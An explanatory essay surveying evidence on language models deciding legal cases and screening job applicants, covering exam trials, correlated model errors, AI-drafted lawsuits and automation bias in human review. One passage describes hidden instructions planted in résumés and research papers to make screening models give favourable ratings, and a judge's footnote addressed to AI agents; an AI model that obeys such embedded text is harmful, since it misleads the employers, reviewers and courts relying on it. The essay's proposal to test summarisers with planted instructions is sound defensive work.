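On the multiple-choice test, GPT-4.1 scored 74% and Bielik 70%. Claude answered 30 of the 50 questions and got 20 right. It ran out of time because of a limit on how fast the team could send it requests.

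The written paper required a reasoned judgment based on the facts of a dispute. Members of the official examining committee marked the answers out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. GPT-4.1 scored 37, Claude 30 and Bielik 8. All three got zero out of 30 for their use of legal provisions. Claude cited articles that don't exist, and Bielik dated its judgment before the appeal. The examiners found that GPT-4.1 had invented a problem that wasn't in the case, though its judgment looked professional at first.

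The team also had GPT-4o mark the three papers against the official criteria and a correct legal analysis, and it gave them 88, 90 and 85. A court that used one model to check another could have approved all three judgments.

The exam is weak evidence about current models. Each model made a single attempt at one case, and the examiners probably knew they were marking a machine's work. GPT-4.1 also did far worse on the car accident than GPT-5, which came out only a few months later.

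But the tasks were also very different. In the car accident case, lawyers had already identified the issue and argued both sides, and the model had to choose between two states. In the Polish exam, it had to work out which provisions applied, resolve every point in dispute and allocate the costs. Karp and colleagues found GPT-4.1 98.6% accurate at checking yes-or-no details in 101 past cases, such as whether the appellant had a representative. The contrast supports using models for such checks much more than for whole judgments.

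### Tests of 2026 models

No published experiment seems to compare the strongest models of late 2026 with human judges on the same fresh cases. The closest is *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, October 2026), which tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on 110 US Supreme Court cases.

The models first read opinions and labelled the judge's outlook on 14 questions, such as whether to follow the text of a law or its purpose. They agreed with law-trained annotators nearly as often as the annotators agreed with one another. They then predicted how an unnamed justice would answer the main question in a case, given a profile of that justice's outlook. Each case had one majority opinion and one dissent with opposite answers, so a model that ignored the profile would be right half the time. Average accuracy was 62%, and the best model, Gemini 3.7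 Flash, reached 71%.

Recent models can therefore reason from another person's legal philosophy to some extent. It is still unknown whether they would decide cases differently if a court told them to adopt that philosophy. GPT-4o did not change its decisions when given such an instruction. Without a profile, the models gave the Supreme Court's actual answer in 91% of cases, probably because they had memorized it. This makes famous cases nearly useless for testing how a model would decide a new one.

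Lawyers have also tested models informally. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes how the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs from a Supreme Court case he had argued and had it answer the justices' questions. He concluded that a robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate. This is impressive for a 2025 model, but it doesn't show how well the model would judge a case, because an advocate only has to make the best argument for one side. Ho and Martin want courts to have their own secure system for testing the leading models. Such a system could supply that missing evidence if judges and models worked separately on the same new cases.

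### The argument for letting models decide

The argument that models should decide some cases runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models apply the law more accurately than judges do.
2. Accurate application of the law, without regard to sympathy, is what makes a decision good.
3. Results from simulated cases carry over to real ones, including those in which people dispute the facts.
4. Models are cheap and don't tire, so they could decide cases that now wait for years or never reach a judge.
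5. Courts can tell which cases are simple enough for a model.

Therefore, courts should let models decide those cases.

The claim about accuracy is plausible for recent models when the law is clear and lawyers have set out both sides. The evidence comes from one car-accident case and, less clearly, one war-crimes appeal. Models have improved quickly, so their failure in the Polish exam may be out of date, but nobody has shown that they would now pass.

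### Whether ignoring sympathy is a gain

The judges in the two experiments seem to have departed from the law for different reasons. In the war-crimes appeal, they were lenient towards a man they had reason to like. Horvat's remorse after the war has little bearing on whether his earlier support was criminal, although it could properly shorten his sentence. A remorseless defendant with the same legal argument deserves the same verdict, so a model that ignores remorse when deciding guilt is probably an improvement on the judges.

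A study of bail by Kleinberg and colleagues, which Posner and Saran discuss, supports the same conclusion. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, but many also considered the seriousness of the crime. A statistical model that predicted flight risk could have reduced jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime. This was possible partly because the law had a single aim that researchers could measure, which Posner and Saran point out is rare.

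In the car accident case, the judges apparently objected to the rule itself. They took part in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap as unconstitutional. Fourteen state supreme courts have rejected caps of this kind. A realist could say that the judges recognised an injustice before the law changed. A formalist could reply that the Kansas court removed the cap openly and for everyone, while a trial judge who quietly avoids it helps one plaintiff, and the next plaintiff's outcome still depends on which judge she gets.

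The formalist reply works best where somebody can change a bad rule quickly. Suppose 1,000 people a year miss a benefit deadline by one day, and officials quietly accept half of their claims. If the agency brings in a model that always applies the deadline as written, it will refuse 500 more people a year, although nobody has changed the law or meant to make it harsher. The agency might eventually notice and ask for a grace period, but the people refused before then would still have lost their money.

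Legal exceptions can help only if the model uses them. In the 50 runs in which the Wyoming rule required the cap, GPT-5 never used the public policy exception that two judges had relied on. The exception may not have properly applied there, so testing models on cases in which it clearly applies would be worthwhile.

Models don't always ignore irrelevant facts either. In the study of Chinese criminal judgments, the models affected by the defendant's sex generally gave women shorter sentences. A model can apply the rule for deciding guilt rigidly and still be biased when it sets the length of a sentence.

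### Agreed facts and contested testimony

The judges and models in both experiments received facts that were already established. The war-crimes file included a statement of agreed facts, and the car accident case included an earlier judge's findings. Neither the judges nor the models had to resolve conflicting testimony or decide whether a document was genuine.

Much of the work in trial courts and benefit hearings consists of establishing the facts. An employer says a worker resigned, and the worker says she was fired. An asylum seeker gives two different dates for an arrest. Applying the law is often easy once the judge has decided whom to believe, so a model that applies it perfectly could still get the case wrong.

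Human judges have an advantage here, mainly because they can ask a follow-up question, order a missing record or give the witness time to explain the two dates. A model could in principle do these things too, but Posner and Saran did not test this, because they gave the model a fixed file. Judges can also watch a witness's face, but this helps less, since psychologists have repeatedly found that people are only slightly better than chance at detecting lies from someone's manner.

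To test properly whether language models judge better or worse than people, researchers would need disputes in which they know the truth but the decision-maker has only conflicting accounts. They could stage an event, have some witnesses lie about it, and let judges and models question everyone.

### Asking a model what a text means

In *Generative Interpretation* (2023), Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman make the more modest proposal that a model help interpret the text while the judge still makes the decision. A court deciding whether "flood" in an insurance policy covers a burst pipe could ask several models, or measure how closely they associate "flood" with "burst pipe".

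*Generative Interpretation* argues mainly from cost. Dictionaries are cheap but crude, and better evidence of meaning is too expensive for many people. If courts committed to using language models to interpret contracts, both sides could predict the result, more disputes would settle, and a large company would gain less by breaking a contract and daring the other side to sue. The paper doesn't claim that models beat careful linguistic analysis in every case.

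The most developed reply is *Generative Misinterpretation* by Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (Harvard Journal on Legislation, 2026). They argue that the method has two separate problems. One is that it is unreliable, because small changes to the prompt or system can reverse the answer. They compare the method to a survey with one respondent and an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot.

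The other problem is that a model's predictions about text may not match what a community of speakers means by a word, so even answers that never change may be the wrong evidence. In The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), Daniel Ho of Stanford objects that people treat chatbots as "a lookup engine for American English" and overlook how companies train and tune them.

GPT-5's perfect record on the car accident weakens the objection about reliability, at least for clear questions, but it doesn't address the objection about evidence. Researchers could test the second objection by asking a representative sample of people what "flood" covers and comparing their answers with the models'. A good match across many disputed words would make the method much more credible.

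Grimmelman and colleagues also object to judging a model's opinion by how persuasive it is. The public accepts a judge's opinion partly because the judge is supposed to have worked from the legal materials to the conclusion. Models can write persuasively without reasoning that way. On the Polish exam, for example, GPT-4.1's judgment looked professional but failed.

Even a good answer from a model can be unfair to the parties if the judge gets it in private. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) compares asking a model for the ordinary meaning of a word to looking it up in a dictionary. But if a contract doesn't cover an issue and the judge asks a model what the parties would have wanted, the reply is more like a report from an expert whom neither side can cross-examine. The judge could reduce this problem by showing both parties the prompt and the reply before ruling.

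### A right to a human judge

Some critics would object even to a perfectly accurate machine. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. In an essay that Stuff republished, a legal researcher at the University of Galway argues that such a hearing requires more than a correct result. Someone has to listen to the defence, weigh competing accounts and recognise remorse or vulnerability, and the researcher argues that a model can't understand any of these as a person does.

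The strongest version of this argument rests on accountability and doesn't depend on what models understand. A court can imprison someone or take away their children, and whoever orders that should have to answer for it. A judge can lose an election or be removed for misconduct, and knows what it is to fear prison. Posner and Saran add that people accept judges they disagree with partly because they can contest who gets appointed. Voters would have no comparable influence over a model trained by a private company.

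One answer is that judges already rely on other people's work. On 4 December 2026 the law professor Lawrence Lessig discussed the rise of AI-written opinions in *Against AI-Shaming v2*. In a related post, which Willison (2026) reproduced in *A quote from Lawrence Lessig*, he argues that important people have always had staff write for them, so it is inconsistent to shame ordinary people for using AI. The comparison extends easily to judges, whose clerks often write first drafts. But it supports using a model to write up a decision better than it supports using one to decide, because few people would accept a clerk deciding the case alone.

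Some people might also prefer a model because they expect the local judge to be prejudiced, and care more about an equal chance than about being heard by a human. This is a good reason to offer a choice, but not to impose a model on everyone. People only have a real choice if they can get a human hearing reasonably soon.

### Deciding which cases are simple

Many supporters would limit models to routine disputes. Posner and Saran suggest that AI could decide low-stakes cases that require only applying rules mechanically, subject to review by human judges. In a 2024 speech, the senior British judge Geoffrey Vos gave pensions, benefits and the calculation of personal injury damages as examples of "broadly mechanical" decisions.

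The Galway essay replies that calling a case simple is itself a judgment, and that a dispute can look straightforward on paper but matter enormously to the person who brings it. The car accident case supports this objection. Posner and Saran chose this dispute over personal injury damages partly because it was humdrum, yet the judges split, and the correct reading of the South Dakota standard is uncertain.

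Courts could avoid some of this by sorting cases by fixed criteria. Estonia has a semi-automated procedure, overseen by human clerks, for claims of up to €7,000. A limit like this is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for what losing would mean to the claimant, and €7,000 could be more than a poor claimant has saved in a lifetime. Sorting by type of case works no better. Taiwan has piloted a tool that drafts complete rulings in drink-driving cases, and although these cases may be repetitive, they can end in a criminal conviction.

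Letting either party move the case to a human judge without giving a reason would help, since they may know about complications that the file doesn't show. But this would work badly for people who don't understand the form or have no lawyer, who are also the people most likely to have small claims. The essay warns of a two-tier system in which some people get a judge and others get a machine, and the poor would probably be overrepresented among those who get a machine.

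### Backlogs and people who get no hearing

Defenders can reply that there are already two tiers, because many people can't afford to bring a claim at all. Someone cheated out of $2,000 may give up because a lawyer would cost more. Without a model, this person would usually get no decision.

Delay matters too, and Article 6 also guarantees a hearing within a reasonable time. When more than 40,000 unemployment appeals were waiting in Nevada, some claimants needed the money for rent. A decision that comes within a week and is right 90% of the time could be better for them than one that takes a year and is right 95% of the time, but it could also be worse if the mistakes are hard to reverse.

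In *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* (Ehrlich, 2026), a lawyer writing for other trial lawyers expects overburdened courts to find AI drafting almost irresistible. That prediction may well be right, but a backlog is a reason to increase capacity, which courts can also do by hiring judges or simplifying a procedure. Nevada cleared most of its appeals before its language model was ready.

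The savings from models are also uncertain. Running one costs very little compared with a judge's time, but the court also has to test it, monitor it and correct its mistakes. The essay from Galway argues that this extra work could cancel out the benefits. The argument is strongest where a person must check every decision thoroughly, and much weaker for small claims in which both parties accept the result.

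Letting a model decide is therefore easiest to justify in a small dispute over documents, when both parties agree to use it and would otherwise get no ruling. It is much harder to justify for disability benefits and asylum claims. Backlogs there can be severe, but the cases often depend on contested facts, and the claimant has no other recourse if the model is wrong.

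## Shared errors, gaming and rising caseloads

A language model that errs no more often than the people it replaces can still do more harm, because its errors may repeatedly affect the same people. Tests of single decisions don't reveal this, or how applicants and litigants change their behaviour once they expect a model to read what they write or can use one to write for them.

### Five employers and one model

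Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject her is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. If they all use one model that errs identically, the chance is 20%. Out of 1,000 qualified people who apply to all five, independent errors shut out fewer than one on average, while the shared error shuts out 200. The five employers together make an average of 1,000 wrong rejections in both cases, so an audit of any single employer would find nothing unusual.

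In a real labour market, the number of jobs also matters. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm, because a firm whose first choice has gone elsewhere moves down its list. Sharing an algorithm changes which ten people miss out. A single algorithm may also be easier to check for discrimination than 90.

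This reply works well for jobs but much less well for loans, because banks don't have a fixed number of loans to make. If five banks share a model that misreads a woman's income, she gets no loan, and another applicant doesn't necessarily get one in her place.

### How a better ranking can lead to worse hires

Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the complaint that sharing an algorithm wastes information. The best-known version is a theorem by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. Two firms each want to hire one person. Each can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate shared ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest candidate still available on its list.

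For example, take three candidates who are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the shared ranking does so 59.8% of the time. (These figures assume that each wrongly ordered pair makes a ranking less likely, by a factor of 0.5 for the firms' own rankings and 0.46 for the shared one.)

| Rankings used | Average value of a firm's hire |
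|---|---|
| Both firms use their own | 1.241 each |
| One firm uses the shared ranking | 1.277 for that firm, 1.229 for the other |
| Both firms use the shared ranking | 1.236 each |

Each firm does better with the shared ranking, whatever the other firm does, but both do slightly worse when both use it than when neither does. The firm that hires second often finds that the ranking's first choice is gone and has to take the second. If it had evaluated the candidates independently, it would often have got its own first choice.

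The theorem holds under two conditions. First, when two independent rankings put different candidates first, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires later must do better when its competitor uses a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate shared ranking that both firms would rationally adopt, even though they would make better hires if neither did.

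The proof starts with a shared ranking that is exactly as accurate as the firms' own. If one firm uses it, the other prefers its own ranking, because of the first condition. As the shared ranking improves, the second firm eventually does equally well with either ranking. By then it is already worse off than at the start, because its competitor picks better candidates. A tiny further improvement makes both firms adopt the shared ranking while they are still worse off.

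The theorem shows that this can happen, not that it is common or serious. The loss in the example is about 0.5%, and it disappears once the shared ranking puts the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves that in games of this kind, firms that choose selfishly always get at least half the total value they could have had. A model that is much better than human recruiters would improve hiring even if everyone used it.

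### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that buying from different suppliers protects employers from shared errors less than one would expect. The study compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% expected by chance. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, the same comparison among 349 models gave 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company were more likely to make the same errors, but so were accurate models from different companies.

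People would show some of this agreement too, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Accurate models will also seem to make the same mistake when the official answer is wrong.

Kim and colleagues' models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer evidence from law is consistent with their findings. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Agreement among several models is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than a court may think.

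Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs, then simulated a market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Even with 20 firms that each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of the applicants rejected everywhere were probably poor candidates, since all the firms in each simulated market were filling the same job.

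Sharing a model also had advantages in the simulations. When each firm had one place to fill and applicants could choose between offers, the people hired got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job when firms shared a model, compared with a sevenfold increase when they ranked people at random. This smaller advantage from sending more applications helps people who don't have time to apply everywhere.

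The best data from real hiring comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. One company, pymetrics, screened all of them using algorithms that scored how people played a set of online games. These algorithms were not language models. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for every one, which is more than would be expected by chance. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

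The researchers contrast this with the experiment that sent 83,000 applications to large American companies, in which rejections by different employers looked independent. The contrast is weaker than it seems because researchers in such experiments make the fictitious applicants similar in quality, while some of the real applicants may have been worse candidates for almost any job. The pymetrics data shows that the same people kept getting rejected, but not how many of those rejections were mistakes.

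### Writing for an automated reader

People who know how they will be scored can raise their scores without becoming better candidates. A job applicant can have a language model rewrite her résumé, which may help because many models give higher ratings to model-written text. This is easy and usually honest, and it may make the résumé clearer. But once most applicants do it, few gain an advantage, and employers can no longer learn much from how well a résumé is written.

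Some people go further and add text that only a machine is likely to notice. Screening software typically extracts all the text in a file, including words too small or too pale for a person to see, and a model can mistake a sentence in the document for an instruction from its user. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding such text in 17 research papers, including instructions to give only positive reviews. In October, The New York Times reported that job applicants were trying the same trick. Greenhouse, a hiring platform, estimated that 1% of the résumés it processed in the first half of the year contained such text.

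Applicants who hide text in their résumés are deliberately misusing the system, and the employer didn't intend to reward that. Hidden text is fairly easy to catch by comparing the text in the file with what a person can see on the page. Polished style is much harder to deal with, because good candidates polish their résumés too.

Gaming is most worthwhile when many institutions use the same model, because a trick that works at one will work at all of them. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a model of gaming in which a trick greatly raises one algorithm's score and leaves the others unchanged, while real improvement raises every score a little. Averaging the scores of several algorithms would then reward improvement more than tricks. Averaging would work less well with language models if they share weaknesses as well as errors.

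At least one judge has started to write for automated readers too. In a footnote to an opinion in *Huffman v. U.S. Steel Corp.*, Nancy Rosenstengel, a federal judge in Illinois, gave instructions to "any AI agent reading this order". A lawyer in the case had answered her questions at oral argument by reading out AI output. The law professor Eugene Volokh wrote in Reason on 2 December 2026 that it was unclear whether the footnote would affect any AI program.

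The judge wrote the note openly and sought no unfair advantage. But a model that follows an instruction in a court order might also follow one in a party's brief, which matters to courts that use models to summarise motions. These courts could test for this by adding such an instruction to old motions and checking whether the summaries change.

### The rise in lawsuits without lawyers

Language models also make it easier to start a case. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts since 2005, excluding those brought by prisoners. They matched these to 46 million docket entries, which record each motion, response, order and hearing. They also ran an AI detector on 200 randomly chosen complaints (the documents that start lawsuits) from each year from 2019 to 2026.

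| Measure | Before | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with a self-represented party | About 11% | 16.8% (fiscal 2025) |
| Self-represented cases per year | 23,210 | 41,490 (fiscal 2025) |
| Docket entries in the first 180 days, per self-represented case | 16.9 | 23.3 (spring 2025) |
| Complaints with AI-generated text | 0.1% | 18% (early 2026) |

By spring 2025, self-represented cases produced 158% more early docket entries per court than before AI. Entries per case rose by 38%, which implies that each court had about 87% more such cases and that the growth in cases accounted for most of the increase.

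The 18% figure covers complaints filed by lawyers and by people without lawyers. Because the sample included only 200 complaints, the true share in the archive could be from about 13% to 24%. People without lawyers were also underrepresented, because the archive relies on uploads that come disproportionately from lawyers, journalists and researchers.

State courts handle far more cases, and the signs of AI there are stronger. In November 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* described a study of complaints in four of these courts. In Santa Clara County, California, the share of complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from almost nothing in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reported that the share among people without lawyers rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, and that about a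 third of lawyers' complaints also showed signs of AI drafting. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) noted that these figures exclude debt collection cases.

The Stanford researchers found that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. They therefore calibrated their detectors on nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had found fake citations, and compared these with filings from before ChatGPT. Shah and Levy's detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, so false alarms can't explain the later rise. But it may have missed a lot of AI text, in which case the 18% figure is too low.

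### Whether AI caused the rise

Widespread AI drafting doesn't prove that AI caused the extra lawsuits, because the same people might have sued anyway and written their own complaints. Shah and Levy say they can't identify a causal effect. ChatGPT reached everyone at once, so they could compare recent filings only with those from earlier years.

The pattern of the increase suggests that AI played a part. The increase is concentrated in cases where much of the work is writing down what happened, such as civil rights complaints, and is nearly absent in complex fields such as patents. It is also national, since in all but six states people without lawyers filed more cases in fiscal 2025 than in any year before AI.

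Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations for the rise in filings. It argues that the rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT, and that growing household debt left more people in legal trouble and unable to pay a lawyer. It adds that federal agencies cut back enforcement of consumer and civil rights law in 2025, which left people to sue for themselves.

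The debt explanation fits the data poorly. People who fall behind on debts mostly end up in court as defendants, but the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly while the number of self-represented plaintiffs nearly doubled. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), a separate study of 2.8 million federal filings, also found that the share of self-represented cases with a fee waiver for poverty fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. If hardship were the main cause, that share should have risen.

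The cutback in enforcement is a more plausible explanation for 2025, but it can't explain the earlier increase. The self-represented share rose from 11.4% to 14.5% in fiscal 2024, which ended before the presidential election.

However, detectable AI drafting is too rare to account for the whole increase. Cohen-Sasson examined civil rights cases and a broad group of other cases under federal statutes. If self-representation had stayed at its old rate, there would have been roughly a fifth fewer self-represented civil rights cases and two-fifths fewer in the other group. But only about 14% of the complaints that people wrote without a court form showed signs of AI beyond the normal false alarm rate. Many people may have used AI in ways the measure missed, such as asking whether they had a case.

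AI therefore probably caused part of the rise, but how much is unclear. Courts could learn more by asking people who file without a lawyer whether they used AI, and whether they would have sued without it.

It is also unclear how much AI helps the people who use it. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI cited more law than those without, but courts dismissed them more often (61.1% of finished cases, compared with 53.6%). This may be because people with weaker claims rely more on AI. Shah and Levy found little change in how self-represented cases ended overall.

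### Whether heavier caseloads push courts to automate

Shah and Levy argue that courts can't easily absorb this work, because only Congress can create more federal judgeships. They suggest letting judges use AI to keep up, or even setting up a new lower court to handle the simplest cases mostly with AI. If courts did this, people's use of language models to sue would have led courts to decide cases with them, which none of those people sought.

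There is good evidence from Nevada's unemployment appeals and elsewhere that backlogs make institutions want AI. Saxena (2026) reported in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* that state judges, some with more than 100 cases in a morning, were trying AI tools to cope. But Nevada's backlog came from the pandemic, and state courts had crowded dockets long before ChatGPT. Civil filings in state courts rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. AI is unlikely to be the main reason for that rise, since only 1% of the 2023 federal complaints that Shah and Levy examined contained AI text.

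The pressure on federal courts also shows less than the number of filings would suggest. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases take no longer to finish than they did before the pandemic. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) reports that Judge Maritza Braswell and many other judges find AI-assisted filings easier to rule on. A clear complaint with some irrelevant citations may well take a judge less time than ten handwritten pages that never state the claim.

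Fake citations add work, because somebody has to check them. By April 2026, Damien Charlotin had counted more than 1,200 cases worldwide in which courts sanctioned people for AI errors, about 800 of them in the United States, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). Software can do only part of the checking. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked models to find them. GPT-5, a 2025 model, caught 84.4% of the errors, but its overall score implies that about six in ten of its flags were false. Newer models would probably do better.

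There is therefore fairly good evidence that AI is bringing more cases to court, but the claim that those cases cause courts to automate is still mostly a prediction.

### Whether the law would change more slowly

A language model learns law largely from past rulings. If courts rely on its drafts, new rulings will resemble old ones more closely, and developers will train the next model partly on these new rulings. Critics worry that each round would make judges less likely to overturn a bad precedent or accept a new argument, until the law hardly changed.

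The evidence for the first step comes from simulated cases, such as a car accident case used by Posner and Saran. GPT-5 never used the exception that let two human judges avoid Kansas's cap on damages. Hedden and Raghavan make a related point about hiring, where a single algorithm may keep choosing familiar kinds of candidate and never learn how others would have done. But no judge in the car accident case had the power to abolish the cap, and a model that follows precedent as a trial judge might still vote to overturn it on a supreme court.

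The second step requires courts to adopt many drafts, because the feedback from one model to the next matters much more when models draft most rulings. Suppose that judges depart from an old precedent in 10% of the cases in which a party asks them to, and that a model recommends doing so half as often as the rulings it learned from. If courts use its drafts in 30% of cases, departures fall to 8.5%. A second model trained on the new rulings lowers the rate only to 8.3%, and later ones barely change it. If courts use the drafts in 90% of cases, the first model lowers the rate to 5.5%, and later models eventually bring it down to about 1.8%.

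Courts seem to be far from that point, since very few federal judges report using AI to draft rulings. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) mentions informal analyses that looked for AI text in federal opinions, but these are a weak basis for estimating how much AI text the opinions contain. Model text can also enter rulings through the parties. Ars Technica's *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* discusses a Georgia divorce case in which the trial court adopted a lawyer's proposed order that contained fake citations.

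Some evidence for the third step comes from outside law. In a 2024 paper in Nature, Shumailov and colleagues found that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models first lose what was rare in the original text, which in law would include dissents and unusual rulings. Other researchers have found that keeping the original text in the training data largely prevents this, and developers can keep using the old rulings.

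Other effects could speed up legal change. Cheaper lawsuits bring more claims to court, including some that no lawyer would have taken on, which gives judges more chances to reconsider a rule. However, Shah and Levy leave open whether filings are becoming more alike as people use the same tools. A new model can also change outcomes immediately, as GPT-4.1 would have done in the Wyoming cases. If a court relied heavily on models, its law might then stay the same for a year and change suddenly with an update.

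There is evidence that some recent models follow stated rules closely in simulated cases. It is conjecture that this will slow changes in the law, and that training models on their own rulings will slow them further. Researchers could test part of this conjecture by training a model only on rulings from before a court overturned a well-known precedent. They could then give it the briefs from that case and see how often it accepts the argument that won.

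## Whether human review, stated reasons and appeal correct wrong decisions

Courts, agencies and companies that use language models usually answer criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision. Human review protects people only if the reviewer notices the model's wrong suggestions and accepts its correct ones. In experiments, reviewers have missed many wrong suggestions and rejected many correct ones.

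### How many errors a reviewer removes

Nevada's contract for its unemployment appeals tool requires that state workers find at least 90% of its decisions correct. Suppose that exactly 10% of the drafts are wrong, that the referee catches half of these, and that she mistakenly overturns 2% of the correct drafts. The share of final rulings that are wrong is then:

0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.068, or 6.8%

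The result depends heavily on how many of the wrong drafts she catches:

| Wrong drafts caught | Final rulings that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 11.8% |
| 18% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 6.8% |
| 80% | 3.8% |
| 100% | 1.8% |

If the reviewer catches 18% of the wrong drafts, her review doesn't change the number of wrong rulings, because she introduces as many errors as she corrects. If she catches fewer, signing every draft unread would result in fewer wrong rulings.

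As drafts improve, referees have fewer errors to correct and more correct drafts that they might wrongly overturn. If only 2% of drafts were wrong, a referee who overturned correct and incorrect drafts at the same rates as before would get about 3% of the final rulings wrong. Review could therefore reduce an agency's errors in the first year but increase them after a model upgrade, unless referees learn to overturn a draft only when they can identify a specific mistake.

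Whether a 6.8% error rate justifies using the tool depends on how often Nevada's referees are wrong without it. If referees working alone get 12% of appeals wrong, the tool prevents 52 wrong rulings in every thousand, but if they get 4% wrong, it adds 28. Nevada doesn't seem to have published an error rate for unaided referees. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites some high estimates for other programmes, including error rates of 20–40% for federal workers' compensation decisions and 44% for food aid refusals.

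A referee's unaided accuracy also affects how well she can review. Suppose she is right 95% of the time and decides every appeal before opening the draft. If her mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, she will catch 95% of the wrong drafts and overturn 5% of the correct ones. Then 5% of final rulings will be wrong, however accurate the tool is. To do better, she has to know when the tool is more reliable than she is and defer to the draft in those cases.

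Nevada tested its tool against referees' old decisions, so any mistake in those decisions counted as the correct answer. A better test would split a random sample of appeals between referees who see the tool's drafts and referees who don't. A panel would then decide each appeal again without seeing the drafts or the referees' rulings.

### Time saved and care taken

Reviewing a Nevada draft takes between 10 and 30 minutes. As a hypothetical example with invented rates, if a 10-minute review caught 30% of wrong drafts and a 30-minute review caught 80%, 10-minute reviews of 40,000 appeals, the size of the state's pandemic backlog, would take about 6,700 hours and leave 3,520 wrong rulings. Reviews of 30 minutes would take 20,000 hours and leave 1,520. The shorter reviews would save the agency about seven hours for each extra wrong ruling. Any agency that uses drafts to save time faces a similar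 tradeoff, and it can count the hours much more easily than the wrong rulings.

Reviewers may also become less careful over time. Skip Daly, a Nevada state senator who criticises the project, told The Nevada Independent, "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." An older experiment, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, supports Daly's worry. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced.

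The study used a simulated AI that was not a language model. But a successful pilot could have the same effect, since reviewers who see good drafts for months have reason to check them less carefully.

Earlier findings on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse are inconsistent, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology. The size of the bias also seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Measurements of the bias in radiologists therefore can't be applied directly to referees in benefits cases.

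### Résumé screeners with a biased assistant

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct a racially biased hiring tool. They recruited 575 people in the United States online and got usable data from 528. In each round, a participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two of another race, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Participants first chose without help, then in later rounds saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or completely biased.

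Without recommendations, participants chose mostly White candidates for high-status jobs about half the time. They did so 90% of the time when the tool recommended only White candidates for those jobs, and 9% of the time when it recommended only non-White candidates. Participants followed moderately biased recommendations almost exactly in proportion to the bias. Even many who called the recommendations poor changed their choices.

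The 90% figure probably overstates how readily people follow recommendations. The four good candidates were so similar that participants lost nothing by using the recommendation to break a tie. Anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate also had to pick two people from one group and one from the other, so even slight reliance on the tool could produce a majority for the group it favoured. The participants were not recruiters and had no real job to fill.

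But real applicants are often nearly tied too, and then reviewing one shortlist at a time can't correct the bias, because each choice is defensible and the pattern appears only across hundreds of them.

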